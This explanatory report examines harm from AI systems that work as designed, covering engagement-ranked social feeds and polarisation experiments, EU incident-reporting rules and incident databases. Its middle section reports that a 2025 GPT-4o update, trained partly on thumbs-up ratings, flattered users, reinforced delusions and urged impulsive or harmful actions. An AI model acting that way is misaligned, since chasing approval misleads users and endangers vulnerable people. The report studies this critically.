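In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

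Suppose a feed's algorithm correctly predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127. The algorithm also correctly predicts that she has a 2% chance of liking a politician's insult and a 1% chance of replying, perhaps to object. The insult scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it appears first, even though she is five times less likely to like it.

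### What people engage with and what they say they want

Epstein and colleagues looked for this gap among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They labelled posts by the values they expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values that each user said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were opposite. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm was more likely to promote. The mismatch was larger among Democrats (−0.23) than among Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

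People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less well. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users, particularly Democrats, reply to posts they disagree with and are then shown more like them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and nobody has yet tested it with an experiment.

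Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets instead. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. Overall, people wanted to see these tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the political ones less (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the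 engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, ranking first the ones each user said they wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and ranking by them may show people fewer views they disagree with. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so the comparison doesn't establish what a platform could do with its full supply of posts. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell as well, without giving people more tweets from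 their own side.

### Switching to a chronological feed

Ratings made straight after reading a tweet do not show whether a feed has a lasting effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

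A companion experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), kept the algorithm but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. None of its eight measures of political attitudes changed, including dislike of the other party.

These results count against the claim that feed algorithms are a major cause of polarisation. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not reveal what it did when people first used it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

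Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected people's party allegiance, dislike of the other party, or life satisfaction.

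The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists, and users who switched to it began to follow more of the conservative ones. A chronological feed contains posts from every account a person follows, so these activists' posts would have stayed in the feed after a switch back. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to the same posts. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but unrecorded characteristics could still contribute to it.

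The but-for test is harder to apply here because it depends on what would have happened if the algorithm had never ranked anyone's posts. Switching the algorithm off shows only what happens when it stops, after it has already influenced whom people follow. An investigator who relied on those results could clear a system that had changed people's opinions.

### Changing which posts rank highly

Other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed but changed its order. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 election. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, a browser extension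 moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. The experiment detected no change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

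Both estimates of warmth are barely statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were responsible. The study included only people whose feeds had at least 5% political content, so the average user might respond less strongly.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger and longer experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. A third promoted compassionate posts without demoting anything, a fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and a fifth favoured posts likely to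 interest both Republicans and Democrats.

Averaged over all five alternatives, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the long-term American trend. Trust in other people rose slightly, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. The added news was one of only two alternatives that significantly reduced polarisation on their own, but it also worsened people's reported experiences.

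The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and the result on polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold. If a ranking had no effect on any of them, at least one of ten independent tests would pass that threshold about 40% of the time. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues makes a chance result less likely, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

With the alternative feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. X's usual feed therefore kept people on the site for slightly less time than the alternatives did, and left them slightly more polarised. A platform may be able to reduce this harm without losing much engagement, at least on desktop computers, where the experiment took place.

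### How the comparison feed changes the result

The experiments look contradictory if one asks only whether algorithms polarise people, but they compared different feeds and measured different things.

| Platform and period | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings about political parties |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological instead of algorithmic | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less content from like-minded sources | None detected |
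| Twitter, February 2023 | Engagement feed instead of chronological, ten tweets from each | 0.17 SD worse about opponents, straight after reading |
| X, summer 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off for seven weeks | None detected |
| X, summer 2024 | Hostile posts moved down for a week | Opponents rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings for six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

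Lasting changes in how people felt about the parties appeared only in the two experiments that ranked or added posts by their content. A chronological feed is an obvious standard because platforms already offer it, but it is not neutral. It shows whatever the accounts a person follows have just posted, which on Facebook and Instagram included more untrustworthy material. Like the lottery for coaching places, it is easy to describe and fairly simple to run, but not necessarily the best a service could do.

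Researchers can also compare using a feed with not using the platform at all. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. The experiment measured the effect of the whole service, including friends' posts and the time people would otherwise spend elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about ranking.

Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the comparison. The studies covered different platforms and elections and used different political measures, and a company can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers. A null result also rules out only effects above a certain size. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they also used people's answers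 from before the experiment.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Politicians and journalists write posts that the current ranking rewards, and they would keep doing so if only a few thousand volunteers saw a different feed. The coaching example needed a similar assumption, that helping one jobseeker did not affect another. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further because writers would adapt to it, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured this effect.

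### Harm without a date or a named victim

A feed ranked by engagement is working as designed when it predicts engagement and gets more of it, so a definition that requires a malfunction leaves it out. If a definition requires an event, an investigator could choose the day a platform introduced the ranking. Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, but that did not suddenly make users hostile to the other party. The investigator could also choose one of the times the platform ranked the feed for a user, but there are billions of these, and almost none does noticeable harm by itself.

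The victim test is harder still to pass. If polarisation scores follow a bell curve, a person with an ordinary feed in the experiment by Stray and colleagues would be more polarised than a person with an alternative feed about 50.8% of the time, barely above chance. An individual user therefore cannot tell whether the ranking changed her views. Users are also unlikely to report the harm. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of participants did not notice that the browser extension had affected their experience.

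Randomised comparison solves part of this problem because it can show that a ranking caused an average change in a group, even if the change is too small for anyone to notice and has no starting date. Platforms can run these comparisons more easily than outsiders, because they already test new rankings on random groups of users and have far larger samples. But they would have to measure hostility or satisfaction as well as engagement.

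An experiment cannot settle whether the change counts as harm. Dislike of the other party, which researchers call affective polarisation, may weaken trust and make political compromise harder. But Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that it makes people support political violence or undemocratic behaviour. The conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues found is even harder to classify. Someone who changes her mind about Ukraine after reading new posts has not obviously been harmed, though she might object to a company's ranking having that influence.

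The OECD definition could include a polarising feed, because it covers continuing circumstances and harm to communities and sets no minimum size for an ordinary incident. Anyone applying it would still have to accept that hostility between parties harms a community, and choose a feed for comparison. The AI Incident Database requires a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience, and making X users slightly angrier for an evening may not qualify. An editor would probably reject the case if they judged the effect on each user separately, but might accept it if they considered millions of users together.

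### Recommender systems in the AI Incident Database

The database contains entries about recommendation algorithms, and Paeth and colleagues discuss two of them. Incident 348, on YouTube's election-fraud recommendations, is about ranking rather than a single video or a death. They consider it unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed any individual viewer. They see a considerable danger to society only if they assume that polarising political discourse is harmful in itself.

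In Incident 761, foreign networks used TikTok's recommendation system to spread election disinformation. Paeth and colleagues group it with long-running influence campaigns, which involve many separate harmful acts that journalists often describe as a whole. Here the ranking helped other people do harm, and an analyst could reasonably put most of the blame on them.

Both entries go beyond a single harmful post, but each involves a recognisable kind of bad content, false claims of fraud in one and foreign disinformation in the other. Neither is about ranking by engagement as such. The feed that Milli and colleagues audited made readers feel worse about their opponents by placing somewhat angrier tweets, many of them from accounts that people had chosen to follow, above calmer ones. This effect did not depend on false claims or foreign agents.

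Their audit could support an entry about that feed because it covers one platform over a few weeks and records which tweets each participant would have seen. An editor might still file it as an issue under the 2026 rule on aggregate studies. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this difficulty by requiring very large platforms to assess systemic risks, whether or not anyone has identified an incident.

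## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

Companies also train chatbots on signals of what people like. ChatGPT's users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, used these ratings to help train an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main language model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of being useful. The update was a failure of the objective, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, much as it would have withdrawn faulty software.

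### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI explained the episode first in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), and then in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which discusses the training.

OpenAI takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

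The April update combined several changes, including to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

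An invented example shows how this can happen even if each reward signal measures exactly what it is supposed to. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user-rating signal is added with weight w, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.75.

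OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and any of them may have contributed to the result. The new reward signal is a likely cause, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates its effect, such as retraining the update without the thumbs ratings. That experiment would have been the equivalent of changing the label in the hospital algorithm.

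### Tests before the launch

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
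| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the update with the existing model in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users. But the test partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

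OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no specific test for it, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

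OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the unwanted behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

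### Why OpenAI could treat it as a malfunction

The training worked in the narrow sense that the model's answers scored well on the reward signals and users in the A/B tests liked them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in general as the pursuit of human approval, where a model's answers appeal more to the people judging them without getting better. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis when it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

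The response nevertheless resembled the repair of a fault. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first statement short on detail, but in a blog post he compared the second to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service goes down (Willison, 2025). He called the problem a personality bug.

OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. This helped OpenAI treat the behaviour as a departure from its stated aims, even though the behaviour followed from what it had rewarded. The coaching service had no written standard that its ranking breached.

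The previous version was even more useful because people remembered how ChatGPT had behaved a few days earlier, and OpenAI could switch everyone back to that model. It served as the comparison policy, so nobody had to design one or argue for it. The release also gave the change a date. Suppose the EU's rules on serious incidents had applied to ChatGPT and the change had caused a listed harm. An investigator using the European Commission's but-for test could have asked whether the harm would have happened without the "malfunction" by imagining that OpenAI had kept the previous version.

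Even with a known date, it can be hard to tell which change caused a harm. CBS News interviewed a woman who had used ChatGPT for screenwriting almost daily for about a year and a half when she noticed its answers change in April 2025. She blames a new memory feature, which let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, for her own "spiral" and those of others she has met. OpenAI accepts that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A user cannot separate the effects of a new memory feature from those of a new model by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but a company could do so with an experiment.

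### What the previous version hides

A comparison with the previous version measures only what the latest update added. Let H be how often a chatbot endorses a harmful plan. The full gap between an update and a better-trained model is

H(update) − H(better) = [H(update) − H(previous)] + [H(previous) − H(better)].

Suppose the previous version endorses harmful plans in 30% of test conversations, the update in 45%, and a model with better reward signals in 10%. Going back to the previous version removes 15 of the 35 percentage points between the update and the better model. Users may regard the remaining 20 as normal because they are used to them. If the chatbot had endorsed harmful plans at the 45% rate since its launch, there would have been no earlier version with a lower rate to compare it with.

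Slow growth would also be hard to notice. Five updates that each added three points would produce the same 15-point increase, but each version would seem similar to the one before. To have an 80% chance of detecting the sudden increase, a tester would need about 160 conversations with each version. To detect the first three-point increase, from 30% to 33%, she would need about 3,800 with each. OpenAI could easily run that many, but in April 2025 its launch process did not include testing for sycophancy.

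Some of the growth in sycophancy may have been gradual. On 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. If more than one update was responsible, the version OpenAI restored may also have been somewhat sycophantic. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure for how sycophantic either version was.

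Some of the most serious allegations concern GPT-4o before the April update. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page lists a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of extensive use. They allege that OpenAI's design choices encouraged dependency. Their claims concern inadequate safeguards as well as excessive agreement. The editors dated the case 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the rollout began, so the update cannot explain it.

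When there is no earlier version of a chatbot to compare it with, testers can use a written standard instead. A tester with the Model Spec could in principle have found that a sycophantic chatbot violated it on the day it launched, so sycophancy present from the start could count as a deviation. But the tester has to know what to look for, and she needs a threshold for how much agreement is too much, since some agreement with users is reasonable.

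### Sycophancy measured in 2026

Later tests compared chatbots with each other instead of with their own earlier versions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) summarises one by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, who presented five leading chatbots with simulated psychosis. GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini often reinforced delusions and encouraged harmful actions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 gave safer answers.

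OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before, so the result for GPT-4o presumably concerns a version that OpenAI kept. OpenAI had described that version as "more balanced" than the withdrawn update, but it did badly compared with a newer OpenAI model. The safer answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude show that a chatbot doesn't have to reinforce delusions.

Work at MIT and Stanford found a more general tendency. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in its summary as agreeing too much and increasing users' confidence in false beliefs. Claude is among the overly agreeable chatbots in this summary but among the safer ones in the other. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can recognise an obvious delusion and still agree too readily about an argument with a colleague. An overall sycophancy score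 could hide this difference.

These findings support the claim that sycophancy can persist without a recognisable fault, but they don't show whether it has risen or fallen over time, which would require running the same test on successive versions. The OECD's summaries are machine-written, and the OECD warns readers not to present them as its official views.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that is also a proxy. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 after eight lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, and that some users had become emotionally dependent on the model. A dependent user might report being satisfied for months, so rewarding long-term satisfaction could encourage dependence.

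### What the databases recorded

The April update easily meets the AI Incident Database's requirement for a specific event, but an editor would also have to find a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience. OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health but did not identify anyone harmed by the update in those few days. The database's page for GPT-4o shows no entry for the update itself, although it may not show every related incident. Most of the chatbot cases there concern individuals, such as a Florida pastor whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism. In a related case involving the newer ChatGPT 5, a Danish tenant was evicted after the chatbot allegedly told him to withhold rent and reinforced his false business claims.

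The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* comes closer to describing a pattern. It combines reports from March to June 2025 about several people, some of them named, whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced. The description does not mention the April update, and the reports began before it. The software that applies the MIT categories filed this record under "overreliance and unsafe use", a category that emphasizes how people used the chatbots rather than what OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to do.

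The AI Incident Database has also accepted an aggregate record, *Incident 1253*, based on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence each week. The record is about mental health crises rather than sycophancy, and it includes no base rate for comparison. If 0.1% of 500 million people had such symptoms in a given week for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, that would be 500,000 people. The editors dated the record 27 October 2025, when OpenAI disclosed the estimate.

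The OECD's monitor does not appear to have an entry for the April update either. That month it did record higher rates of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) in other new OpenAI models. OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) calls this a malfunction and classifies it as a hazard because the news report described no actual harm. The sycophantic update could have qualified as a hazard for the same reason.

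The OECD's monitor later recorded harm to individuals, as in *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). A later entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), covers nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. That is enough material to examine long conversations closely, but 19 people are too few to show how common the harm is.

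One of the monitor's entries, unlike the AI Incident Database's records, treats sycophancy itself as an incident. That entry, on the MIT and Stanford research, describes the problem as "systemic", names no victim and does not depend on a malfunction. It appeared in April 2026, when the research was in the news, almost a year after OpenAI withdrew the update.

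## Reporting duties that do not depend on a single event

Some reporting duties depend on a rate or an ongoing risk rather than a single event. EU law has such rules for medical devices, high-risk AI and the largest online platforms, and researchers have proposed similar methods for AI in general. Most of these rules and methods don't require a date or a named victim, but they can still miss a system whose objective was wrong from the start.

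### Trend reporting for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents individually, much as Article 73 of the AI Act requires for high-risk AI. They must also watch for harm that is too minor or too familiar to report each time. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation (EU, 2017) requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side-effects. This duty applies only if the increase is large enough to affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the resulting risks are unacceptable given the benefits.

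The definition of an incident that the European Commission quotes from these rules covers malfunctions, undesirable side-effects, user errors caused by a device's ergonomics, and inadequate information from the manufacturer.

MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from a group of representatives of the EU's member states, explains how a manufacturer finds a trend:

1. It records in its technical documentation how often it expects each kind of event, and sets thresholds.
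2. It chooses a statistical method and an observation period.
3. It collects events from around the world and compares them with the thresholds.
4. If there is a significant increase and the risk seems unacceptable, it reports the trend to the authorities in the countries concerned. They can make their own assessment and demand corrective measures.

The home-visit example from the discussion of the AI Act shows what this comparison can detect. Suppose the software that chooses which patients nurses visit is a medical device, and its manufacturer lists a return to hospital as an expected side-effect. That classification is questionable, because MDCG's examples of side-effects are reactions such as skin irritation and nausea in people who used a device, while the harm here falls mostly on patients whom the nurses did not visit. If there are 10,000 patients a year and about half are expected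 to return to hospital, an increase would be significant in a simple one-sided test at the 5% level only if there were at least about 82 more returns than expected.

| What happens | Returns expected | Returns observed | Increase | Significant in one year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses visit patients with good prospects from the launch onwards | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0 | No |
| Nurses first visit patients with poor prospects, then an update switches them to patients with good prospects | 4,800 | 4,950 | 150 | Yes |
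| Nurses visit patients with good prospects, then a fault cancels every visit | 4,950 | 5,000 | 50 | No |

The first two rows end with the same ranking and the same number of people in hospital. The manufacturer may have to report the second case, unless it raised the expected rate when it released the update. In the first case there is no increase to report, because the 150 avoidable returns were already part of the expected rate. More data would help reveal the fault in the third row, because among 100,000 patients the fault would cause 500 more returns and the test would require only about 260. The first case would still go undetected, because the increase is zero however many patients the manufacturer counts.

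Discovering the loss later might not lead to a trend report either. When a manufacturer finds a new kind of non-serious event, MDCG tells it to analyse the event, update its risk file and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The event then counts as expected, and only a further increase could be a trend. MDCG also suggests that a correction can count as effective once the number of events falls below the threshold. A manufacturer can therefore close a case by bringing events back to the rate it documented, even if a better design would do much less harm.

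Article 88 leaves some room for a better comparison, because the expected frequency can relate to a category or group of devices. If most similar products sent nurses to patients with poor prospects, the expected number of returns might be 4,800, and 4,950 would stand out in the first year. But each manufacturer still writes the expected rate into its own documents. MDCG notes that the EU also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A manufacturer with a poor ranking could therefore have a duty to improve its product while having no trend to report.

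The EU is revising these rules. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission's December 2025 proposal would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and the device rules both impose on medical devices with AI. It is unclear whether the reform will change trend reporting.

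### Monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs for as long as the system is in use, whether or not an incident occurs. Providers must follow a written plan and check that each system continues to meet the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight, and the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

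In principle, Article 72's monitoring duty suits harm that builds up slowly. A provider could use the monitoring data to find out which patients or jobseekers benefit most from help. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that Article 72 does not specify a method of analysis. The coaching system's provider could check every year that the predictions were accurate and that 80% of coached jobseekers found work, and conclude that the system was working well. To find out how many more people would have found work if coaching had gone to those it helps most, the provider would have to run a trial or estimate the gains from coaching in some other way.

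Even a provider that found the loss could argue that the Act's risk rules don't cover it, because those rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights rather than employment. The 150 additional patients in hospital fit the rules better. Article 72 does not require a provider to send its results to an authority, but Article 20 requires it to inform the authorities if it learns that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty could cover the patients, provided that somebody compared the ranking with a better one.

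### Systemic risks on large platforms

The wording of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, fits failures of the objective more closely. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessments are due at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact.

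Because the duty extends to a service's design, an assessor does not have to find a malfunction. Article 34 requires platforms to consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, so it covers a feed that ranks posts by engagement even when the feed works as intended. The effects can be actual or foreseeable, and the assessor does not have to identify when they began or name a victim.

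But the platform carries out the assessment itself and has considerable freedom to choose what to measure. It could cite the experiments in which a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation, and give less weight to those in which moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the other party. Independent auditors and the Commission can challenge its choice, but they need evidence from the platform to do so.

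The Commission has acted on both access to evidence and the design of feeds. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. Those features work as designed, and the case does not require anyone to identify an injured user. The preliminary view shows that the Commission is willing to apply the duty to a product's design, though it is not a finding that TikTok broke the law.

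An employment service is not an online platform, so Article 34 would not apply to the coaching system. If a similar law covered public services and listed unemployment among its risks, the service would have to consider who gains and who loses from its ranking. It might still say that 150 jobs among 10,000 people were too few to be a systemic risk. In a national service with five million jobseekers, the same proportion would be 75,000 missing jobs, which would be harder to dismiss. The service could calculate that figure only by comparing its ranking with one that favoured people with poor prospects.

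### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that regulators and researchers could use without waiting for companies to report. It starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event, and T the period. The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for that harm, in each of two periods. Dividing harm by exposure helps show whether a system has become more dangerous or whether more people are using it.

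Good data for either quantity are rare, so the method ranks the evidence in tiers. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or they cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues' main case study concerns chatbots and self-harm, and compares 2024 with 2025. The subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harmful event occurs when the chatbot encourages such thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.

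Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count, so they worked from figures published by OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to Americans using any chatbot, estimated at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of chatbot answers that were undesired, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

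| American chatbot conversations | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| With an undesired answer (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm as a share of exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm therefore rose by about two thirds, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", but warn that total harm can still be large and growing when the label applies. They call a pattern "escalating" when the risk per exposure rises and exposure does not fall, and "concentrating" when fewer people face a greater risk. The fourth label, "receding", applies when neither risk nor exposure is rising. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they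 gave "mitigating" a probability of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

The totals are less certain than the direction of change. OpenAI measured undesired answers in conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot probably does better in ordinary ones, so four million may be too high. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. They reasonably argue that a bias matters less if it is the same in both years, because it cancels out of the comparison. But ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period, so any error from applying its figures to other chatbots would have grown.

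Incident databases contained almost none of this harm. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching records from 2024 and 12 from 2025 in the AI Incident Database. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and articles about general patterns, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. They explain that a case reaches such a database only after it passes several filters, and that one of these is somebody recognising the harm as an AI failure. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. If nobody names the pattern, the case will probably never be recorded.

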